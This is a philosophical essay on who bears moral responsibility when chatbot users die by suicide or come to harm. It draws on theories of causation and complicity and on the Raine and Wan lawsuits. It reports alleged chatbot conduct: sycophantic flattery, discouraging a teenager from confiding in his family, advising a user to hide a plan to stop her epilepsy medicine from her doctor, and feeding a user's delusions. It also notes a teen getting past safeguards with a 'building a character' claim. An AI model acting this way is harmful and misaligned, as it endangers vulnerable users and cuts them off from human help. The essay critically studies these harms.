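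In many cases somebody is responsible but outsiders cannot find out who. The Raines are largely in this position, although emails and testimony might identify the people they want to hold responsible. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone responsible for everything that happened over seven months of conversation, but possible to find out who decided against an automatic handover to a human.

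Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define a "problem of many hands" as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible, according to a review of their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A company that hides its records makes the responsible people harder to find, but on this definition it does not create a problem of many hands.

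A lab could contribute to a user's death without anyone there behaving badly. Suppose the policy writer tells the model to stay in the conversation because she has good reason to think a classifier will detect danger. The engineers set a high threshold for the classifier to interrupt people because they have been told the model will guide anyone in trouble towards help. Each relies sensibly on the other, and a suicidal teenager talks to the chatbot for months. It would be hard to blame either the policy writer or the engineers.

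But someone else may be to blame for the way the work was divided. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the paper was assigned to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If it wasn't, nobody is directly responsible, but the person in charge of assigning papers is responsible for that gap. A manager who never asked anyone to check how the policy and the classifier worked together would be in a similar position, at least if checking was part of the manager's job.

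Van de Poel and his co-authors also distinguish five senses of responsibility, including blameworthiness and accountability, and one can be present without another. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act together.

Thompson concedes that after a financial crisis or a huge oil spill, the damage may exceed what we can fairly blame on individuals, even when we add all their faults together. This point is less persuasive for a single death. One careless driver can kill someone, so a death is not too large a harm for one person, or a few people, to be responsible for.

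### Does blame shrink as contributors multiply?

*The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) holds that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault matching shares of compensation. So blame may not be a fixed amount that a hundred contributors to a death would split at one per cent each, even though courts sometimes divide compensation in roughly this way. We need to know what counts as a contribution before we can tell whether each person's blame shrinks as more people contribute.

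The simplest test of whether a person caused an outcome is whether it would have happened without them. This test gives the wrong answer when there is more than one sufficient cause. If lightning and an arsonist's match each start a fire that would have burned the forest down, the forest would have burned without the match, but the arsonist is surely a cause. Lawyers have a better test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and, in its developed form, to Richard Wright. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that it belongs to a set of things that actually happened, which together were enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The match and the lightning both pass this test because each was enough on its own to burn the forest down.

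Halpern's main objection is that Wright never says exactly what "enough" means. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poison and the drinking together seem to be enough for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it even though her poison played no part. The difficulty is worse when a user dies by suicide, since nobody knows what would have been enough.

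Even if we could settle the facts, the test would only sort people into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, the degree of responsibility. A person who is not a cause gets 0. A person who is a cause gets

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive and scores 1.

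Suppose that a chatbot has five safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier, an automatic crisis message, a time limit for minors and a human reviewer. All five fail and a user dies, though any one of them would have prevented the death. If the classifier had worked, the user would have lived without any other change, so k = 0 and the classifier's failure scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The same is true of the other four. The scores add up to 5, and if a sixth such safeguard had also failed, each failure would still score 1. The failures of four colleagues therefore do not lower the score of the engineer responsible for the classifier.

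Responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern measure it, does shrink as the number of contributions grows if each is sufficient by itself. Suppose that three influences pushed a user towards suicide: the chatbot's flattery, a persona that discouraged him from seeing friends, and a reply that gave him false reassurance. Any one would have been enough, so removing the flattery alone would not have prevented his death. The death would depend on the flattery only if the other two influences were removed, so k = 2 and the flattery scores 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, as do the persona and the false reassurance. With ten such influences, each would score 1/10.

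A real death could combine the two patterns. If the same user was exposed to all three influences and all five safeguards failed, each influence would score 1/3 and each failed safeguard would still score 1. The people who left out a safeguard would then be more responsible, in this causal sense, than the people who made the chatbot dangerous. Their higher score fits the fact that any one of them could have prevented the death, though it may seem unfair to them.

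Jiang and Naumov use a stricter test, under which people are responsible only if they alone could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. They imagine two factories that each release 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If the factories act at the same moment, neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival, so neither is responsible. By this test, nobody would be responsible in the case of the three influences, but everyone would be in the case of the five safeguards. The second result also has a drawback, because when several people are responsible, each may point at the others in a "circle of blame", as Jiang and Naumov (2025) warn in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*.

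Someone with a low score can also deserve a great deal of blame. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them a score of 1/2, and under Jiang and Naumov's test neither is responsible. Yet hardly anyone would think either gunman was innocent, or only half guilty of murder.

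### Knowledge and fault

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and do not claim to measure moral responsibility. They account for what a person knew with a separate number, the degree of blame. This is the average of the person's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

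Suppose the product manager leaves out a safeguard because she believes there is a 90 per cent chance that another one will catch a dangerous conversation. She scores 0 if it does, because there is no death, and 1 if it doesn't. Her degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Now suppose she had ignored a test report showing that the other safeguard failed half the time. Judged by what she should have believed, her degree of blame is 0.5. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation and leave it to others, such as a court, to decide which belief matters.

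Neither the degree of responsibility nor the degree of blame measures fault. Two doctors might give the same drug, knowing the same risk, one because it is the patient's only hope and the other because he can't be bothered to look for something safer. If both patients die, the doctors have the same degree of each, even though only the second doctor has done wrong.

The formula is also insensitive to the size of each person's contribution, which is partly why Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition". He describes an election in which one person controls 1,000 votes, which he can split between candidates, and another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the formula gives the first a responsibility of 1 and the second still gets 1/2. In a similar model of fine-tuning, a rater who contributed one score could be assigned half as much responsibility as the researcher who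 decided how all the scores would be used.

Judgements about duty also affect what we count. Halpern considers a patient, Billy, who stays ill because his doctor did not treat him. Ninety-nine other doctors did not treat him either, and any of them could have cured him. Halpern excludes them by adding assumptions about what is normal, since we expect a doctor to treat her own patients but not everyone else's. The five failed safeguards likewise count as failures only because we think the company ought to have provided them. Someone who thinks a chatbot company has no duty to employ human reviewers would count four.

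### Contributions too small to notice

Some contributions are so small that they may make no difference at all. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with a victim wired to a machine. At first, each torturer turns his own victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in agony. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

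Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Shelly Kagan objected in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we don't need to appeal to sets. If a thousand turns take someone from comfort to agony, he argues, some turn must make a difference the victim would report, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it. Julia Nefsky replied that the change from comfort to agony may have no such sharp steps.

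On either view, it matters that the torturers know they are together causing agony. ChatGPT's users knew nothing comparable when they clicked thumbs-up, and most only meant that they liked an answer. OpenAI used those clicks in training the sycophantic update of April 2025, so a great many people each made the model very slightly more flattering. The researchers who decided how much the clicks would count made a much larger contribution and were in a far better position to find out its effects.

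### Taking part in a shared wrong

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally participate in what a group does are accountable for the wrong the group commits, whatever difference their own part made. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had been absent. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable for the destruction, even if he did not want civilians to die, because he meant to do his part in the raid.

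This would explain why employees of a lab can't dismiss a death because their own work was a small part of the product. But the airmen were trying to destroy a city, whereas a lab's employees are trying to make a chatbot that people will like, and a user's death is a side effect that nobody wanted. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult 2024) connects complicity with being indirectly responsible for someone else's wrongdoing. If that is right, the employees can be complicit only if somebody at the lab did wrong. Building a chatbot is not wrong in itself, but it is wrong to release one to teenagers while knowing that it endangers them, which the Raines allege OpenAI's executives did. An employee who knew of such a decision and helped carry it out could be complicit in it, but one who had no reason to suspect anything would not be.

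Philosophers also disagree about whether an accomplice has to contribute anything to the harm. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner holds that all accomplices' wrongs are causal, while Michael Moore holds that many are not. A designer might build a manipulative persona that the lab tests and then drops before launch. Because she willingly took part in the project, Kutz's principle might make her accountable for a death that her persona did nothing to cause. Gardner's view seems better here. We can criticize her for what she tried to do without blaming her for the death.

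Kutz's principle may also treat major and minor contributors too much alike. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman similarly objects that accomplice liability in criminal law ignores how deeply each person was involved. Kutz can answer that people accountable for the same harm need not deserve the same response. An executive who approved a dangerous release might deserve public condemnation, while an engineer who reluctantly fixed its bugs might owe the family only honest testimony.

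### How far back complicity goes

The executives who approve a release take part knowingly in the fullest sense, as do the researchers and product managers who have seen the evidence of danger. Most raters know they are helping to make a chatbot but have no reason to think anyone is doing wrong, but a rater who keeps seeing replies that encourage self-harm and agrees to give them high marks does. Publishers that license their archives to a lab also take part by choice, but a newspaper's back issues have little to do with how a chatbot treats a teenager in crisis, and the publisher has no control over that.

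The people who wrote the training text are even further removed from the death. Suppose a woman wrote about her depression on a public forum in 2012, and a lab's web crawler copied the post years later. She did not join the lab's project or know that it would exist. Her post made no noticeable difference to the model, and it would have mattered only if an enormous number of other texts had been missing. Parfit faced a similar question about whom to include in the group that causes a harm, and he counts only the smallest group whose acting differently would have prevented it. The man would have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Fred Astaire is not one of the killers, because it would have been enough for the gunmen to act differently.

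A forum user who urged suicidal strangers to kill themselves did something terrible and is to blame for the harm his posts did to their readers. That does not make him complicit in a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot ten years later, unless he could have foreseen that his words would be used this way. People who publish online today can foresee that labs will probably train models on what they write, but expecting this is different from taking part in it. Someone who planted thousands of pages in the hope of teaching models to encourage suicide would be a different case. The woman on the forum was writing to other depressed people, and any duty to consider what a model might learn from her post belonged to the people who decided to train one on it.

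## Does the user's own choice release the makers?

In a suicide, the last act is the user's own. This gives the makers of a chatbot two defences that do not depend on how many people built it. They can argue that the user would have died anyway, so the chatbot made no difference. Or they can admit that it made a difference but argue that the user still decided freely.

### Would the user have died anyway?

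So many people use chatbots that some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbots wrote, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how many. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* gives an estimate of 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week. In October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to The Daily Aus, which is roughly a tenth of the world's population. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and its users were as likely to die by suicide as other people, the number who died in an average week would be

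14,000 × 0.1 = 1,400.

The suicide rate gives nearly the same answer. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021. At that rate, about 71,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year, or 1,370 a week. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman made a similar calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson, starting from 15,000 suicides a week and estimating that 1,500 of those people were ChatGPT users.

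These figures are rough, since ChatGPT's users are probably younger and richer than average. They also include people who used it only for unrelated things, such as recipes. But if one in ten of the 1,400 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, that would be 140 deaths a week, or more than 7,000 a year. Courts and newspapers have heard of a tiny fraction of that number. Several dozen transcripts that end in a death are therefore no more than we should expect even if chatbots were harmless.

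Chatbots could do some harm without it showing in suicide statistics. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by one per cent, about 14 more people would die each week, or some 700 a year. Nobody could detect that increase in the statistics, because WHO's estimate of all suicides rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021. A one per cent fall in users' risk would be equally hard to detect.

Even a precise figure for the average effect would not show whether a particular user would have lived without the chatbot. If using a chatbot multiplies a person's risk by R, and never protects anyone, then the share of users' deaths that would not have happened without it is (R − 1)/R, which is about one per cent for R = 1.01 and half for R = 2. But chatbots may well protect some people and harm others. Suppose that in one week they prevent 30 suicides and cause 20, so that deaths among users fall from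 1,400 to 1,390. Chatbots are then saving lives on balance, but 20 people have died who would otherwise have lived. The 30 survivors are a reason to keep chatbots available, but they do not excuse carelessness that led to one of the 20 deaths, just as the patients a surgeon saved last year do not excuse her for operating drunk.

Discussing his estimate, Altman said "We probably didn't save their lives" and wondered whether ChatGPT could have given better answers, rather than arguing that it was harmless. He was describing a failure to rescue people, which we usually blame less than helping to harm them, but the families allege that ChatGPT did harm.

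We also rarely know that a particular person would have died anyway. WHO reports that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it, so even people in a very severe crisis usually survive. And if a person would otherwise have died a year later, whoever hastened the death still took a year of life from them.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

Fortune (2025) reports on seven lawsuits in which the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. OpenAI attributes the Raine case to an existing illness, but it could not do so in these cases if the plaintiffs are right. However, Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* points out that many people who die by suicide show few outward signs of distress, so relatives may not know what someone was hiding.

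Researchers have studied what chatbots write more thoroughly than what happens to the people who read it. In August 2025 a team led by Ryan McBain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study in which they put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each chatbot every question 100 times. None directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but their answers to less extreme questions were inconsistent. Fortune (2025) reported that the team did not test back-and-forth conversations, although many young people use chatbots that way. That same month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies to be dangerous. Neither project could show whether a reply had changed what anyone did.

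In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers assigned people at random to different voices and topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had possibly been harmful, most often by making delusions worse. The true number could be much higher, because staff would have recorded chatbot use only if it came up. It could also be lower, because patients who are becoming more deluded may talk to chatbots more.

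The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to it for four weeks, while 104 others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those with access, considerably more than in the waiting group. But the team had trained Therabot on examples of good therapy, and staff monitored its conversations. Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general product that isn't monitored this way.

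Many users also say that chatbots have helped them. Techdirt cites a survey in which one in eight young people had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and over 90 per cent of those said it had helped. Thirty users of Replika, a companion chatbot, have reported that it saved their lives. One ChatGPT user valued being able to admit to suicidal thoughts without anyone calling the police. These reports deserve the same weight as the families' accounts, but they leave out anyone who died after a bad conversation. The families' accounts have the opposite weakness, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

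The same trait could explain both sets of reports. Platformer notes that labs generally train models to be agreeable and supportive, which can comfort a person in difficulty but can also turn into sycophancy and feed a delusion. To find out which happened to a particular user, we need his conversations and some idea of how he was living before they began.

### Free and informed choices

Even if the transcripts show that a chatbot made a difference, its makers can argue that the user's own choice releases them, a defence with a long history in law and ordinary morality. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave its classic statement in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They imagine a man who throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze then spreads the flames and the forest burns down, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger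 deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. Neither forest fire would have happened without the cigarette, but in the second case a free, deliberate and informed act by another person came between the cigarette and the fire.

Suppose someone drops a lit cigarette, which starts a small fire, and a stranger then deliberately pours petrol on it. The stranger's act is an intervening choice. If such a choice breaks the chain of responsibility, the person who dropped the cigarette isn't responsible for the blaze that follows. The makers of a chatbot would likewise not be responsible when a user kills himself after talking to it.

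Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a choice is not free and informed if the person was a young child, severely mentally ill, under pressure or mistaken about what he was doing. They also recognize that one person can be responsible for what another does by persuading or helping him. A man who spends weeks urging a despairing friend to end his life has done something terrible, even if the friend decides freely. The families accuse ChatGPT of this kind of influence, which is very different from leaving a cigarette in the bracken.

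Another exception applies when somebody has a duty to prevent the choice that the person makes. In 1990 Martin Lynch died by suicide in a London police cell. The officers knew he was at risk, though a doctor had found no sign of mental illness. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that his choice did not release the police, because they had a duty to guard against it. It also halved the damages, since Lynch shared responsibility for his death. The reasoning is persuasive outside a courtroom too, because a guard whose job is to stop prisoners from harming themselves cannot excuse his neglect by saying that a prisoner harmed himself.

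A chatbot company has far less power over its users than the police have over a prisoner, so its duty to its users is weaker. But OpenAI had instructed its model not to enable self-harm and to recommend help to people in danger, so it had accepted some responsibility for how its product responded to users.

### Four users

A 50-year-old woman with an incurable disease might use a chatbot to put her papers in order and then die by suicide, having thought about it for years and discussed it with her family and doctors. The principle that a user's own choice releases the makers works well in this case. Her choice is her own, and it would be insulting to treat her as something a chatbot acted upon. If the chatbot had pressed her to go ahead, its makers could be to blame for failing to prevent that, but her decision would still count heavily against holding them responsible for her death.

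Few of the adults in these cases resemble her. Techdirt cites the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which explains that thinking becomes less flexible in a suicidal crisis and that people lose their normal ways of coping. An adult may be able to manage his money that week and yet be unable to imagine feeling better in a month. His choice is then less than fully free, so it does not completely release the makers. But it would also be wrong to treat everyone with suicidal thoughts as incompetent, because that would justify taking a great deal of freedom away from people, many of whom are in no immediate danger.

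The second user is a minor, like Adam Raine at 16 or Sewell Setzer at 14. We hold teenagers responsible for things like cheating in an exam, but we do not let them sign contracts or buy alcohol, because they are worse at weighing a permanent loss against present misery. OpenAI's own terms required people under 18 to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, so it did not consider them able to take on the risks alone. The chatbot may also have influenced the choice. According to court records that PolitiFact quotes, when Adam was comparing the chatbot with his brother, it told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and described itself as his friend who had seen everything. If messages like this made him less willing to talk to his family, they removed some of the alternatives he was supposed to be choosing from.

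A person with delusions may act deliberately and still not know what he is doing. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit alleging that when a man with bipolar disorder told ChatGPT about his delusions, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he had died, his choice could hardly have released the company from responsibility, because it would have rested on false beliefs that the company's product had helped to sustain.

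However, that would not be enough to blame the makers, who must also have been at fault. A delusion can be hard to recognize. A message about being followed might come from a frightened woman with a violent former husband, and a chatbot that treated her as delusional would harm her. The makers have much less excuse if the user has written for weeks about secret messages in the chatbot's replies and the chatbot has agreed with him each time.

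Bowen Wan did not choose to die. She was 31 and had epilepsy. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the complaint her parents filed in October 2026. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that her medicine affected her speech, which she wanted to improve for interviews. The parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for coming off the medicine and advised her not to tell her doctor. At an appointment in January, she declined a blood test that would have measured how much of the drug was in her body, and the chatbot allegedly praised her for declining. She died about two weeks later. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

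She was an adult who made her own choices. She knew she had epilepsy, presumably knew that ChatGPT was not a doctor, and did not tell her own doctor what she was doing. But she wanted to speak more fluently and may not have understood the risk she was taking. On Hart and Honoré's account, a person who acts on a mistake does not break the chain of causation, and if the allegations are true, the chatbot had encouraged her mistake. A doctor who gave a patient the same advice could not defend himself by saying that she had followed it. Her parents allege, according to Law360, that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

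The advice to keep the plan secret seems worse than the plan. Doctors sometimes take patients off this kind of medicine gradually, and a chatbot could explain that without doing wrong. Her doctor could have judged whether she should stop at all, and the alleged advice took away that protection. It is less certain that stopping the medicine killed her, since people who take their medicine faithfully also sometimes die this way.

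OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about a day after she died. Retiring the model protects later users, but it doesn't affect whether anyone was to blame while the model was running.

### OpenAI's reply in the Raine case

OpenAI gave its fullest answer to the claim that it was responsible for a death in its November 2025 court filing in the Raine case, which NBC News described in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Some of the company's arguments were purely legal, such as its appeal to Section 230, a statute that largely protects online platforms from suits over the content they carry. The others can also serve as moral arguments.

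OpenAI says that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he used ChatGPT. This makes it less certain that he would have lived without the chatbot. It does not show that OpenAI behaved well, because a company that knows some of its users are already suicidal has more reason to be careful with them. The argument also weakens the company's claim that Adam misused its product, since the more his illness explains what he did, the less we can blame him for it. Both claims could be partly true if he was ill but still able to make some decisions, but OpenAI cannot give full weight to both.

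It also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from a website and at least one other AI system. This is a good reply to the accusation that ChatGPT gave him information he would otherwise have lacked. The people who ran the other sources may also deserve blame. But the Raines also accuse ChatGPT of discouraging him from confiding in his parents. A public website does not do that, so his use of other sources doesn't show that he would have been just as isolated without ChatGPT.

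OpenAI's best evidence of care is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines accept that it repeatedly gave him a suicide hotline number, but they dispute whether this was enough, given what else it was writing to him. By April he was sending hundreds of messages a day, so the warnings must have made up a small part of what he read. The repetition also weakens the company's case in one respect, because if someone ignores the first few suggestions to call a hotline, it becomes less reasonable to rely on the next one. Ateev Mehrotra, a Brown University professor who worked on the RAND study, told the Associated Press that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person", whereas a clinician can act to protect a patient.

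According to OpenAI, Adam also got around the safeguards. His parents say he did this easily, for instance by claiming he was "building a character". A safeguard against suicide is meant for people who want to get past it at that moment, so it should withstand a simple false claim, especially from someone who had already told ChatGPT a good deal about how he really felt. We could not fairly blame the makers if he had fooled ChatGPT with an elaborate deception that would also have fooled an attentive adult.

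The weakest argument is that Adam broke the terms of use. OpenAI forbids people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, to bypass its protections or, if they are under 18, to use it without a parent's consent. Users also agree that they use it "at your sole risk". People can take on risks by agreeing to them, as climbers do, but only if they understand those risks. Hardly anyone who accepts the terms imagines that the chatbot might come between them and their family. The ban on using it for suicide is an even stranger reason to blame a user, because OpenAI instructed the model to stay in the conversation with a suicidal person. The company therefore expected such people to write and wanted ChatGPT to reply. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

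The rule on parental consent is a stronger defense. It would matter if Adam's parents had known about the rule and ignored it, but a company that does not check anyone's age can't expect a sentence in its terms to relieve it of much responsibility.

### Parents and friends

OpenAI also mentions the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". Adam had told ChatGPT that he reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. OpenAI says it included "difficult facts" about his life because it had to respond to specific allegations. Telling grieving parents that others failed to respond is cruel, but that does not make the claim false, and family and friends can in principle share responsibility for a death.

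We should judge the people around the user by the same conditions as the makers, and the main difficulty is establishing what they knew or could have known. A boy may spend more time in his room for many ordinary reasons, and the signs look obvious afterwards because we know what they were signs of. According to Adam Raine's parents, he told ChatGPT repeatedly that he was suicidal but never told them. His statement that people had ignored him is better evidence of how he felt than of what they saw, since someone who is depressed may take a distracted answer for indifference.

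A 16-year-old friend who half understood a hint has an even better excuse. An adult who clearly recognized the danger and did nothing would have no such excuse. We could blame that adult severely without blaming the company any less, because one person's fault does not reduce another's. OpenAI's phrase is also awkward for the company, because if the distress was obvious to people who saw a few signs of it, it should have been more obvious in the transcripts.

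A teenager's silence does not show that his family was cold. In *What should we do about chatbots?*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt gives some reasons why many teenagers find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a therapist or even a friend: it has no waiting list, it never runs out of patience, and it has no other life in which they might not matter. Even a loving parent cannot match that patience and availability at two in the morning. Harcourt wants schools to ask pupils whether a chatbot is really making time to see them. Such lessons could help young users make better-informed choices, though they would do less for someone who already knows what a chatbot is and still prefers it.

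### When the user helps to write the story

Voinea and colleagues offer the most detailed argument that a user's part in shaping a chatbot's replies does not release the company. The user sets the subject, corrects the chatbot's tone and may give it a name and a character, so he might seem responsible for the result as a co-author.

One argument begins with the claim that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with fiction. The claim comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compares novels to the props in children's games of make-believe. A child who treats a cup as a stethoscope knows it is a cup. In the same way, a reader can weep for a character without thinking he exists, and a user can love a chatbot while knowing it is software. One example is a woman called Ayrin, who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend, "Leo", and said that he was not real but that his effects on her life were.

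Next they compare chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist writes every word, and the reader puts the book down at the end. A game's developers set limits within which players make choices, and they can change the game later. A chatbot adapts to each user, draws on the user's real life and is available at any hour, with no chapters or levels to suggest a stopping point. Its makers therefore have the least control over the content of the three, which on the face of it should make them the least responsible.

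Voinea and colleagues reject that conclusion, because controlling individual words is only one way to prevent foreseeable harm. For example, Replika's makers found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users and changed them. Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies deliberately blur the line between fiction and life. When a chatbot writes "I missed you", it invokes the norm that a friend ought to write back. It also remembers earlier conversations, flatters the user and appears in a window that looks like a chat with a friend. The company therefore cannot blame users for losing track of the distinction.

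The argument depends mostly on this last step. If users were only pretending, they would know what they were doing, and their choices would be informed in Hart and Honoré's sense. Voinea and colleagues accept that most users can probably keep the fiction separate from their lives, and they worry mainly about children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments. Their case is therefore strong for a 14-year-old like Sewell Setzer, but it fits Bowen Wan badly. If the complaint is right, she wanted to know how to stop taking a medicine and believed the answer, so she was not playing make-believe. The conditions of foresight and control still apply to her case, but the comparison with novels does not support applying them.

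Voinea and colleagues treat the company as a single agent, so they show at most that the user's part in the conversation does not release the company from responsibility. They do not say which people inside the company should have acted.

Techdirt objects to stories about "suicide machines" because they reduce a death with many causes to one and draw attention away from warning signs that came before the chatbot. Such stories may also do harm. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips described the "Werther effect", the influence of published accounts of suicide on later suicides, and guidance for journalists warns against sensational headlines for the same reason. Techdirt also warns that companies blamed for every death will make their chatbots stop responding or only repeat a hotline number. People who have nobody else to talk to might then feel beyond help.

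These are good reasons not to demand that a chatbot prevent every suicide, and not to assume that a company is at fault whenever a user dies. But even Techdirt holds that we can reasonably expect chatbots to avoid encouraging suicide or explaining how to do it, though it adds that determined users will sometimes get around the protections. The Raines accuse OpenAI of failing to meet that modest standard, and say their teenage son did not have to try very hard to get around the protections.

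## What did the companies know, and what could they have changed?

We can blame someone at OpenAI for weak protections only if they knew or should have known about the danger and could have reduced it. Much more evidence on both points has come out since the Raines sued in August 2025. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users are suicidal, and more than 40 current and former employees have talked to reporters. After a mass shooting in Canada, the public also learned what the company had done about a user whose messages its staff had read.

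### Foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing a death

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate may change substantially. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, 120,000 people a week are telling ChatGPT something like this, and the company can be practically certain that some of them will soon die.

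OpenAI cannot tell which of the 1.2 million users will die by suicide. At ordinary suicide rates, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million, only about one in 860 of that group would die that week, so a prediction that any particular user in the group would die would almost always be wrong.

How much a person must foresee depends on what we are blaming them for. A manager who leaves out a safeguard puts every suicidal user at risk, so it is enough that she could foresee the kind of harm, as with the builder's uncovered trench. But a lifeguard is to blame for ignoring a drowning child only if he saw the child, or was looking at his phone when he should have been watching the water. Likewise, to blame someone for failing to rescue Adam Raine in particular, we would have to show that they knew about Adam or had a duty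 to find out.

The lifeguard with the phone is culpably ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a similar case, in which a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read a recent journal article that warns against this. He is at fault for neglecting his reading. It is harder to decide whether he is also to blame for the baby's eyes, since a colleague who neglected the same article may never have had such a patient. Luck matters much less at a chatbot company, because a manager at OpenAI who doesn't find out how the chatbot treats suicidal users can be sure that it has many such users.

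We also have to avoid judging people by what we learned later. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. People tended to think the ending they had heard had been likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. This is hindsight bias, and anyone who reads a dead boy's chats is open to it. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote and did before they knew the outcome.

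### Early warnings

Some of OpenAI's staff foresaw this kind of harm five years before Adam died. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested its language model in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger now says that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." At the time of her tests, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and distraught users were writing online that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Krueger and others thought the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

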